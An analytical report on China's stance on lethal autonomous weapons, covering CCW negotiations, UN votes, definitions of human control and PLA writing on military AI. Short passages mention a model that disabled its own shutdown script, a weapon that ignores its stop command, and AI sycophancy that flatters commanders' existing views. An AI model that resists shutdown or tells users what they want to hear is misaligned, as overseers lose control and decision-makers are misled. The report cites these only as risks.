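The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that meet either of its two main conditions, being unpredictable or targeting people. This would cover any weapon with all five of China's traits, because nobody can limit the effects of a weapon that kills regardless of target. But the ICRC would also ban a gun that automatically shoots anyone who crosses a fence, even if it had an off switch, while the switch would keep the gun out of China's unacceptable class.

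Armies will not want to accept the ICRC's proposal, because it would take away a way of attacking enemy soldiers, who are usually lawful targets. The ICRC replies that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not risk breaking the law, for instance by shooting soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would get hold of these weapons. In the 2022 paper, Chinese diplomats asked the GGE to separate weapons against people from weapons against equipment, as the ICRC does, but they did not use this distinction to decide what to ban. The ICRC repeated its demands on 21 November 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), after CCW members agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument whose legal status they have yet to decide.

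### Is there anything in the banned class?

Critics object that almost no weapon would meet China's definition, and that using one would already be illegal because humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks. Such a weapon would also be of little military use, since it would attack anything, nobody could stop it, and it might attack the side that launched it. Kania thought in 2018 that the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, partly because its commanders valued central control so highly. She also warned that a ban on such weapons might be only symbolic, and could implicitly legitimise all the others.

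Mako also argues that using weapons outside the ban could still break the law in practice. For example, a drone with an off switch might mistake a farmer for a soldier, and its operator might not notice in time. The proposed ban would not cover that drone, although armies have much more reason to buy it than the weapons the ban covers.

Chinese delegates do not accept that their definition is narrow. Delegates to the GGE interviewed for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) said that rapid progress could soon lead to weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. Banning a weapon before any army depends on it has some merit, and a clear rule against a type of weapon is easier to apply than one that requires arguing about each attack.

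But the delegates' reply addresses only part of their definition. Weapons without human oversight may well exist soon, and the learning weapon in the table is one example. China would not ban it unless it was also indiscriminate, and the delegates give no reason to think that such weapons will have all the other traits in the definition.

A better defence of the Chinese position is that an army might build a weapon with all five traits by accident, even though none would order one. TC260's examples of misbehaving AI include a model that disabled a shutdown script. A weapon might also fail to respond to its stop command, and then learn to treat everything that moves as a target. The definition would cover that weapon even if it had an off switch, because what matters is whether anyone can actually stop it. But a ban would help only if governments had to check for such faults before using the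 weapon, and China's paper does not require any particular test.

Qiao-Franco and Bode attribute the narrow definition to competing interests within China. Diplomats support a legal ban, while people working on the economy, technology and defence have different views on how much autonomy is desirable. Defining LAWS narrowly keeps uses of AI that China considers beneficial outside the ban. This explanation is more convincing than pure cynicism because it also accounts for the doubts about autonomous weapons that China expressed in 2016, when it had little to gain from exaggerating them.

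### What "appropriate" human involvement leaves open

Most of the autonomous weapons that armies are likely to want would fall into the acceptable class, or between the acceptable and unacceptable classes. Mako reports that China wants "appropriate" human involvement in the weapons it would not ban. The 2022 paper's phrase is "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, from development to use. Neither phrase specifies when a person must act. Either could mean that an officer approves every strike, approves a type of target before launch, or only monitors the weapon and can stop it. Military writers say a human is "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the last. Mako thinks China's approach is closer to "on the loop".

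One operator might supervise 50 drones that each give ten seconds' warning before attacking. The operator could suspend any of them at any time, so the swarm would seem to meet China's most concrete requirement. But if ten drones found targets at the same moment, the operator would have an average of one second to look at each target. The paper does not help to decide whether that counts as human control. China could have set a minimum decision time, limited the number of weapons per operator, or required weapons to stop when they lose contact.

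China has some reason not to set a single rule for human involvement. A system that defends a ship against missiles may have seconds to react, and it would be useless if an officer had to approve every shot. China wrote that human involvement should take account of the battlefield and the type of weapon, and few specialists would disagree. "Tiered and categorized regulation", which China recommended in 2021 and 2022, would be a sensible way to vary the rules by weapon without making them vague, but China has not said what the tiers are.

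It left the details to governments, which "should decide on their own specific measures". In 2016 China had complained that national weapons reviews vary between states and have no binding force, a complaint that now applies to its own proposal. Mako adds that China, like the other major powers, reveals very little about its own reviews, so outsiders would mostly have to take each government's word that its weapons are acceptable.

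Responsibility is also unsettled. The ministry wrote in 2021 that a human must be the "final subject of responsibility", but did not say which human. If one of the 50 drones kills a family, the operator can say there was no time to look, the commander can say the operator had a stop button, and the manufacturer can say the drone passed its tests. Mako also describes what China wants as "meaningful human control", but this is one of the two phrases China rejected as vague in 2016, and China has not proposed a more exact one.

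## How has China acted in negotiations and votes on autonomous weapons?

From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) tried to turn phrases such as "human control" into text for an international agreement. China supported the talks and says it will support negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature". But China abstained in October 2026 when 163 countries voted at the UN to call for negotiations.

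### How the CCW makes a rule

The CCW is a framework treaty. It leaves the rules on particular weapons to separate protocols, of which it has five, as Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, explains. A protocol on autonomous weapons would normally go through these steps:

1. The CCW's parties give an expert group a mandate to discuss the subject or draft text.
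2. The group adopts a report and sends it to the parties.
3. The parties decide whether to open negotiations, either at an annual meeting or at the review conference they hold every five years.
4. The negotiators finish a protocol and the parties adopt it.
5. Each government decides whether to be bound by it.

The first four steps require consensus. The parties last adopted a protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

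China has the same veto as Russia and the United States. But if Russia objects to a text first, other delegations that dislike it don't have to say so. So a delegation that stays quiet may be content with the text, or may be glad that someone else is objecting to it.

The GGE spent three years on the first two steps. Its mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Elements are parts of an agreement, such as a definition or a prohibition, and an instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Governments could therefore work on the text until 2026 without saying whether they would accept a treaty.

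### China and the rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, kept a "rolling text" of these elements and revised it as governments commented. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, described the January 2026 version for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. Several of its passages concern matters on which China had already taken a position:

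| Subject | Rolling text, January 2026 | China's earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as LAWS | Based on identifying, selecting and engaging targets; no definition of "lethal" | 2022: lethality is one of the five traits of an unacceptable weapon |
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | 2016: "human judgement" is too vague; 2022: "necessary human-machine interaction" |
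| Learning | A weapon may not "significantly" change its mission parameters unless a person intervenes | 2022: learning counts towards a ban only if the weapon has the other four traits |
| Development | Governments may develop prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures | 2018: a ban should cover use only |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | Recommended, not required | 2016: national reviews vary and bind nobody; 2022: governments should decide on their own measures |

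China had reasons to object to parts of the chair's text, such as the lack of a definition of "lethal" and the phrase "human judgement". The qualifier "context-appropriate" may have made that phrase easier to accept, since China also wants human involvement to vary with the circumstances. The text on legal reviews was already close to China's later view, and the complaints about it came from observers who wanted the reviews to be compulsory.

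These comparisons show where China might have resisted, but not whether it did. Governments did much of the bargaining in informal consultations, including two rounds in June 2026 and three in August. At the formal sessions, a written statement goes online only if the delegation submits it, according to in den Bosch's remarks in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the last session's opening. The lack of a published Chinese amendment is therefore poor evidence that China had none to propose.

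The group, which works by consensus, adopted its report in September 2026, so China must at least have chosen not to block it. Løvold thinks the final version was heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia.

China also helped to pay for the talks. It and five other countries funded ten delegates' attendance at the final session through a sponsorship programme, and it donates annually to the office that supports the convention so that developing countries can take part. These contributions are small, but they suggest that China did not want the talks to collapse.

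Other governments went further. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin. A year later, more than 70 countries supported negotiating on that basis, according to Automated Decision Research.

### "When the conditions are mature"

The month after Brazil's statement, China told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it supports negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). Before negotiations begin, it wants consensus on "working characterisations" of LAWS (a provisional description of what they are) and on the scope of regulation. It also called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" and welcomed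 the GGE's progress.

There is a good argument for agreeing on a definition before negotiating. The governments that banned blinding lasers knew which weapon they were discussing, but governments now disagree about whether autonomous weapons include a drone that an operator can recall. If they open negotiations without settling this, they may keep arguing about definitions for years.

The definition and scope are also what the negotiations would be about. A government that thinks a ban is too wide can say so during negotiations, or it can prevent them from starting by refusing to agree on the scope. Requiring consensus makes the condition even harder to meet, and in effect makes China's support for negotiations depend on the agreement of the governments that least want them. If 127 of the CCW's 128 parties agreed on a description of LAWS and only Russia did not, there would be no consensus,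 and by China's formula the conditions would still be immature.

The formula also looks more cautious than China's call in April 2018 for negotiations on a ban on use. A month after the First Committee speech, China did not mention a binding instrument on LAWS in its working paper for the CCW's annual meeting. It supported further discussion under the existing mandate, wanted "substantive progress as soon as possible", and asked governments to balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate military security needs". The omission doesn't show that China had changed its position, because a short paper about the whole convention can leave things out.

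It is hard to tell whether the conditions are now closer to being met. At the GGE's last session Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said governments had made significant progress on several subjects, including the characterisation of LAWS. The group then agreed on a set of elements. China could reasonably reply that the elements contain too little to negotiate from, especially if Løvold is right about how much the group removed. The formula would be much easier to test if China listed the points it still considers unsettled.

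China's arms control white paper of November 2025 warned about combining AI with dual-use chemicals, a danger that existing law already covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, to which China belongs, bans developing, making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and has international inspectors. A laboratory that used AI to design a nerve agent for war would break that treaty. China can therefore ask for action on AI and chemistry without accepting a new limit on its own forces, whereas a protocol on autonomous weapons would impose one.

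### The votes and the REAIM declarations

General Assembly votes cannot make a treaty binding on any country, but they show which governments want one. Every UN member can vote in the First Committee, and the full Assembly then votes again. The first four rows of the table give the First Committee's results as votes for, against and abstaining.

The other rows concern the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started outside the UN. REAIM declarations are non-binding and cover military AI in general.

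| Date | What governments were deciding on | Result | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First resolution on LAWS, asking the Secretary-General to collect views | 164–5–8 | Abstained |
| November 2024 | Second resolution, adding talks in New York open to all states | 161–3–13 | Unconfirmed |
| November 2025 | Third resolution, asking the CCW to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations | 156–5–8 | Unconfirmed |
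| October 2026 | Resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations" | 163–5–9 | Abstained |
| February 2023 | REAIM in The Hague, "Call to Action" | More than 60 countries endorsed it | Endorsed |
| September 2024 | REAIM in Seoul, "Blueprint for Action" | About 60 countries endorsed it | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | REAIM in A Coruña, Spain, a set of principles | 35 of 85 countries endorsed it | Did not endorse |

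CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists China among the eight countries that abstained in 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* give the totals for the next two years. The full Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution that December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). China's votes in 2024 and 2025 are unconfirmed, so its two known abstentions do not prove that it has abstained every year.

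China was one of nine countries that abstained in the vote of 29 October 2026, according to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, an AFP report in the Straits Times. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) gives the vote totals and lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

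China abstained on the 2023 resolution and, unlike some other countries, did not later move to opposition. Israel and North Korea also abstained in 2023 but later voted against. The United States neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained on it, but by 2026 it was voting against. Russia and Belarus voted against in both years, joined in 2023 by India, Mali and Niger.

AFP's report gives no Chinese explanation for the 2026 abstention. It quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, who sees a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in China's position. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, she connects this ambiguity to the formula about mature conditions. Her explanation is plausible, because a government that supports negotiations in principle but considers them premature would have a reason to abstain.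 If she is right, China was objecting to the start of negotiations rather than to being bound, since the Assembly requested negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying a treaty.

Three weeks before China abstained in the vote, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's arms control chief, called at the UN for stronger multilateral efforts on arms control (China Daily, *China urges stronger arms control cooperation*, 2026).

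Votes on military AI in general seem to be easier for China than votes on LAWS. In 2024 the First Committee approved, by 165 votes to 2 with 6 abstentions, a resolution that encouraged voluntary cooperation on responsible military AI and focused on matters other than LAWS. The United Nations does not list China among the eight countries that opposed it or abstained, so China either voted in favour or did not vote.

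China endorsed the first REAIM declaration but neither of the next two, although all three were non-binding. It often says that the UN should be the main channel for arms control, and REAIM operates outside the UN. But that was also true when China endorsed the first declaration in 2023, so it does not explain the change by itself. The two refusals are evidence against the idea that China endorses every non-binding statement on military AI.

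### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the GGE's report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of the year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days over two years. The United States wanted to spend five years on a non-binding document.

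On the first day Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to how observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, would take part. It demanded that observers speak only at the end. No other state supported this demand, so China did not either, according to a DPA report cited in International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Governments then weakened the proposal in closed meetings, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructed:

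- By Thursday evening, delegates had put "consider and formulate" beside "negotiate" as an alternative, and "instrument or instruments" beside "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty.
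- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words about prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia reportedly refused to accept either of the terms "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions". The parties agreed that a group of experts should elaborate an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. According to A News, Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". She also acknowledged that people could see the glass as "half full or half empty" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

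Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) names the United States, Israel and Russia as the arms producers that voiced opposition, while nearly 100 countries pushed for quick adoption of binding rules. Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China. He had no obvious reason to protect China if its delegates had openly led the resistance. His comments don't show whether they raised smaller objections in the closed meetings or supported the majority there.

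The resulting mandate closely matches China's October 2025 statement and resembles the order of work China had asked for. The talks stay in the CCW, every decision still needs consensus, and governments have two more years to settle the definition and scope before they choose a legal form. This does not mean that China's delegates argued for the outcome or preferred it to the earlier drafts.

China also did not get the "comprehensive review" of how governments were implementing the convention that it had asked for in its working paper the year before. Disputes over procedure prevented the conference from carrying one out.

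Supporters of a treaty may now leave the CCW, and Løvold thinks that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to. Governments agreed the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, where no single country could block them, and China has joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way could be much stricter than anything Russia would accept in Geneva, but it probably would not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons. China therefore has some practical grounds for insisting that the CCW is the most appropriate forum, though this position also preserves its veto.

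### Cautious support, or support that costs nothing?

On a favourable reading, China is a cautious supporter of a treaty. It has spoken in favour of binding rules since 2016. It pays for other countries' delegates to attend the talks, did not support Russia in its dispute over the agenda, and abstained in 2026 when several military powers voted no. Its demand for a definition is normal in arms control, and its armed forces are large enough that a vague rule could cause them serious problems.

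A sceptic would reply that none of this has limited any Chinese weapon. China supports a treaty but sets no date for it, and wants it to follow an agreement that any party can block. The weapons it has proposed banning are also ones armies have little reason to buy. Since Russia and the United States raise the objections, China can keep its reputation with the countries that want a treaty while developing autonomous weapons with the same legal freedom as the countries that voted against one.

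The sceptical reading fits the October 2026 vote better. The Assembly asked China only to support starting negotiations in China's preferred forum, where it would keep its veto. A yes vote would have carried very little legal risk, since it did not require China to accept a particular ban or even a binding text, but China still withheld it. The best defence is that China thought negotiations would fail without an agreed definition, but this would be more convincing if China had said which parts of the September elements fell short.

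However, China's support could be sincere even though it has required no concessions so far. Russia's objections have spared China from having to choose between accepting a negotiating mandate and blocking one itself. If Russia and the United States dropped their objections, China would have to make that choice, which would reveal more about what it wants. The experts' new mandate may force a smaller choice sooner, because they have to recommend a legal form by 2028. If China proposed a binding protocol with a definition wide enough to include weapons that armies want, that would be strong evidence that its support is sincere. Another call to wait, with no list of what is missing, would support the sceptics.

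## What do Chinese military thinkers say, and does military practice fit the diplomacy?

PLA officers and researchers have argued in print since at least 2017 about how much of a war should be run by machines. Most want a human commander to make the final decision, but they usually mean decisions about whole campaigns, whereas diplomats in Geneva disagree about who should decide on a single attack.

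### Intelligentised warfare

PLA writers divide modern war into three stages. In mechanised war, machines replaced human strength. In "informatised" war, which began to take over in the 1990s, networks connected the weapons, and armies competed to gather information and keep it from the enemy. In "intelligentised" war (智能化战争), AI does some of the thinking that people used to do. Xi told the PLA in October 2017 to speed up the shift to intelligentised war. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) reports that by 2020 the PLA's National Defence University had made intelligentised war the leading idea in its strategy textbook.

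The writers did not agree on what the term meant. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) surveyed 52 articles that Chinese official media published between October 2017 and December 2020, 69% of them in the *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper. Most did not define the term directly. One definition described AI that would "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence" across the armed forces.

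Many of the articles treated data, algorithms and computing power as the keys to victory. For example, when a fleet is looking for an enemy ship, satellites, radars and drones may all report possible sightings. Software combines the reports that show the same ship, ranks the targets and suggests a weapon for each. If staff officers need an hour to do this, the ship will have moved by the time they finish. A force that needs only a minute can attack while its enemy is still reacting to the previous situation.

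AI appeals to Chinese military thinkers partly for its speed and partly as a chance to catch up with the United States. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentisation a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Some writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey also expected cheap robots to help weaker armies defeat stronger ones.

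### How much should machines decide?

PLA strategists see the most room for autonomy in the air. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, describes two kinds of combat they foresee: the pilot of a "mothership" directing autonomous drones, and a swarm of drones overwhelming the enemy by numbers. They also expect autonomous systems to gradually replace front-line soldiers. A Chinese article quoted in The National Interest's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare* predicted, "Human fighters will fade away from the first line of fighting".

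AI would change command too. In the debate that *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes, officers and AI would normally make decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, went further in an article for the journal *China Military Science*. Zhu proposed that algorithms draw up the best plans and that AI automate decisions in real time, according to *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report. The university specialises in communications and ground command, so these decisions may include how to route data or move troops as well as when to fire.

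A minority of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey thought war would become too fast and complex for people, so machines would eventually replace them completely. Most disagreed, arguing that people still have to design and manage the machines, that war is about influencing a human enemy, and that officers are more creative and less predictable than software. Some cited Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war.

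These are good reasons to keep human generals, but weaker reasons to have a person approve every attack, because hitting a truck takes little creativity. Most of the writers wanted firm human command of strategy but only limited human control over machines in tactical fighting. Autonomous weapons are used mostly at the tactical level, so an officer can sincerely insist on human command and still want weapons that choose their own targets.

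The PLA has repeated the principle of human command increasingly often. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Jaehwan Lim counted 45 *PLA Daily* articles in 2018 that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. But the newspaper's articles on AI also rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share making this point rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, which explains most of the increase.

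Nothing appears in the *PLA Daily* without official approval, so Lim's keyword count is good evidence of the position the PLA wants its officers to hear, though it can't show what individual officers believe.

### Doubts inside the army

A human commander's final say is a weaker safeguard if the AI only confirms what the commander already thinks. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the *PLA Daily* called AI "sycophancy" a "severe threat" to military decisions. The newspaper blamed training on human feedback, which teaches models to please their users. A commander who expects an attack from the north might get an assessment that exaggerates the evidence for the north and leaves out the alternatives. The commander would still make the decision, but with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

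Three weeks earlier the paper had complained of the opposite problem, that some troops trusted their new equipment too little. According to Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng*, a Vietnamese account, it said that some units stored advanced systems like treasures instead of training with them. It did not name the units or say how common this was. If the complaint is accurate, outsiders can learn less than they might think about how the PLA would fight from the autonomous equipment it buys.

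The writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey also worried that an enemy could cut off AI's electricity or networks or feed it false data, and that AI copes badly with unfamiliar situations. Some feared that AI would fail to tell civilians from soldiers, that operators far from the fighting would grow numb to killing, and that nobody would know whom to blame afterwards.

Some Chinese military thinkers also worry about escalation. Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute, wrote in *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (2026) that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgements and that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. In 2019, a retired Chinese major general told a Beijing forum that robots would save soldiers' lives but make war easier to start, Huang reported in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war*.

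But not all PLA writers want to slow down for that reason. Several in the survey thought that faster decisions would favour whoever strikes first. Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer that the PLA may seek this advantage over the United States. Theirs is a foreign interpretation of articles, not war plans, but it does show that officers can disagree about whether the same speed is a danger or an advantage.

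In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two top generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector, on the seven-member Central Military Commission. Lim points out that officers who fear punishment have a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and that an AI system relying on their reports would repeat the exaggeration. The *PLA Daily* largely avoids this problem. According to UNIAN's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом* (2026), Lim found that the military press writes a good deal about false data but hardly ever connects it with the purges.

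Nouwens suggests in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that the leadership might even use AI in command to get around disloyal officers. She adds that this would raise the risk of escalation, because people would not understand how the PLA reached its decisions or what data it had used. So far, this motive is speculation, and Lim's count gives no sign that the PLA is preparing its officers for this use of AI.

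### What the PLA tells foreign audiences

Meng Xiangqing led the Chinese delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore, in May 2026. According to Global Times, Meng said that humans must keep the final decision over weapon systems, and that China opposes developing or using lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. Meng warned that letting algorithms decide matters of life and death could lead to a loss of control and even make scenes from *The Terminator* real.

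Meng went further than Chinese diplomats have at the CCW. In 2018 they wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, but Meng opposed development as well. In its 2022 working paper, China proposed banning only weapons that have all five of the traits it listed. The weapons Meng described have roughly two of them, since they are lethal and lack human control. A ban in Meng's words would probably cover a swarm that hunts soldiers without a data link.

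Meng did not propose a ban. China can oppose a weapon without offering to ban it, and Meng repeated the diplomats' formula about a binding instrument "when conditions are mature". Still, Meng's statement is surprisingly broad if, as some scholars think, the armed forces are one reason the diplomats' definition is so narrow. Meng may have felt free to speak broadly because a conference speech does not commit the PLA to anything.

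Defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin made a similar argument in March 2026 while criticising the United States. A reporter had asked about American demands that AI companies allow the military unrestricted use of their products, and about the use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang said people must control all relevant weapon systems and objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" (China Daily (2026)). Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) reported more PLA commentary on American wartime AI at about the same time. Other governments can now apply Jiang's standard to Chinese weapons.

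The defence ministry's annual conference, the Xiangshan Forum, met in Beijing in September. Dong Jun, the defence minister, asked governments to "strengthen risk assessment, experience sharing and the establishment of rules and governance" (The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*). These proposals for talks and procedures would not rule out any particular weapon.

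Shang Shimin, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, said more bluntly that humanity is unconsciously giving up control of technology, according to Pei (2026), *直面风险挑战 探寻解决之道*, a *PLA Daily* report on the forum. Foreign delegates raised the same fear. *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) quotes Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, as saying AI was "compressing the strategic timeline", and a vice-president of the ICRC called for human judgement over the use of force. The ICRC (2026) had also taken part in a panel on unmanned systems at China's World Peace Forum that summer.

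Retired officers are freer to suggest who should act. Zhou Bo, a former PLA senior colonel, said at Tsinghua University in mid-2026 that China and the United States should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. At the same event, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said he wanted the two countries to discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define (Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

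### Arms control scholars

Guo Xiaobing, director of the arms control centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, explained at the Xiangshan Forum why rules for new technology lag behind those for nuclear weapons. Nuclear arms control has mature treaties and ways to check compliance, while AI changes quickly, has civilian uses, and involves many more companies and institutions.

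Guo's point is a particular problem for China's own proposal, which separates acceptable from unacceptable weapons partly by whether people can suspend them. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could let a drone that needed permission act without it, and the drone would look the same. An inspector would have to examine the software and probably test the weapon.

Zhao Weibin, a researcher at the forum's secretariat, complained that outer space and cyberspace have too much "soft law" and no "hard law". Several other experts thought the same was true of new technologies in general. Anyone who holds that view should want negotiations on a binding rule to start soon, but China abstained when the General Assembly's First Committee voted on 29 October 2026 to call for them.

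Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, blamed geopolitical tension for the delay in reaching global consensus. At a 2025 event described in EIN Presswire's *China: Experts call for international cooperation*, she also said the public knows too little about the risks of military AI, and wanted a better-informed debate to become a basis for policy. Such a debate will be difficult while the PLA keeps most of its programmes secret.

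### Arms makers and their suppliers

In 2018 Zeng Yi, an executive at the state-owned arms maker Norinco, predicted that future battlefields would have no people fighting. Norinco stood to gain if armies believed him, and one executive cannot commit the PLA to his forecast. A different Zeng Yi, a scientist and the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

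China's large state arms companies have struggled to develop AI, so the PLA is also looking for commercial suppliers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 requests for AI-related work that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were small, and the deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. It wanted software to forecast political events, combine intelligence, help choose targets and detect American ships and submarines. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

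The researchers think the PLA wants decision aids partly to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. This fits badly with the *PLA Daily*'s praise of human judgement, since an officer who needs a machine's help to decide is less able to notice when it is wrong.

The requests show what the PLA wanted, but not what it received. None was for a major weapons system, and the researchers had no access to classified requests and largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for later work. The requests therefore reveal much more about command software than about weapons that select their own targets.

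The Straits Times reports that it is unclear which AI models the PLA uses, though Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA is building on Chinese large language models. A developer's views on military use may matter little once it has published the model's weights.

### Do the known systems fit the diplomacy?

Chinese weapons makers and officials often call a system "autonomous" (自主) without saying which tasks it does alone. A drone that flies its own route and keeps formation is autonomous in one sense, even if a person chooses its target. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) found that Chinese weapons advertised this way built on existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that outsiders could not easily judge how advanced they were.

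The table compares six publicly reported systems with Meng's statement that people must keep the final decision.

| System | Type of evidence | Reported human role | Fits Meng's statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Virtual commander" for war games | Press report on PLA research | Runs only in simulations | Yes |
| Air strike planner, August 2026 | Public unveiling | Commanders and pilots use it to rank targets | Yes, if they really decide |
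| Battalion decision aid, April 2026 | Developers' paper | Supports a commander | Yes, if the commander can reject its advice |
| Control of more than 80 aircraft | PLA request, not a product | Not specified | Unclear |
| Drones at the September 2025 parade | State television's claim | Not specified | Unclear |
| Armed drones and robot dogs | Press report | Have "the power to fire" | No, if they fire without approval |

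The virtual commander is the easiest case to reconcile with China's diplomacy. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* reports that researchers at the National Defence University keep it in a laboratory, where it leads simulated forces, and that the PLA forbids AI to lead real ones. The strike planner described in Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) also fits, at least in theory, because it ranks targets for people who then order the attack.

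The battalion tool is harder to judge. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that it made decisions 43% faster than human commanders and that the PLA has already deployed it. The account rests on a paper by a PLA-affiliated team, and no outsider seems to have confirmed it. The added speed could give officers more control if they use the time saved to check the machine's advice, but less if they use it to attack sooner.

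State television, cited by Tiền Phong, says the parade drones can coordinate with each other automatically. Neither that description nor the request for a system to control 80 aircraft shows whether an operator would approve every attack.

None of the six weapons clearly has all five traits in China's 2022 paper, so the PLA could probably keep them all under China's proposed ban. This is unsurprising because the ban is so narrow, and it is weak evidence of how much control people have over the weapons. Mako argues that the definition leaves out many autonomous capabilities China is developing.

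The armed drones and robot dogs are the most likely to contradict Meng's statement. Casawi's *World's first AI military commander developed and confined in a Chinese lab*, apparently a copy of Chen's report, says that frontline units are getting more freedom of movement and "the power to fire", while people keep firm control at headquarters. The phrase could mean that the machines carry guns and fire when an operator tells them to, which would be consistent with Meng's statement. If it means that the machines decide when to shoot, the PLA has kept people in charge of the campaign, as the *PLA Daily* promises, but has broken Meng's promise in Singapore that people would control the weapons.

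## How has China presented its civilian AI policy at international summits and the UN?

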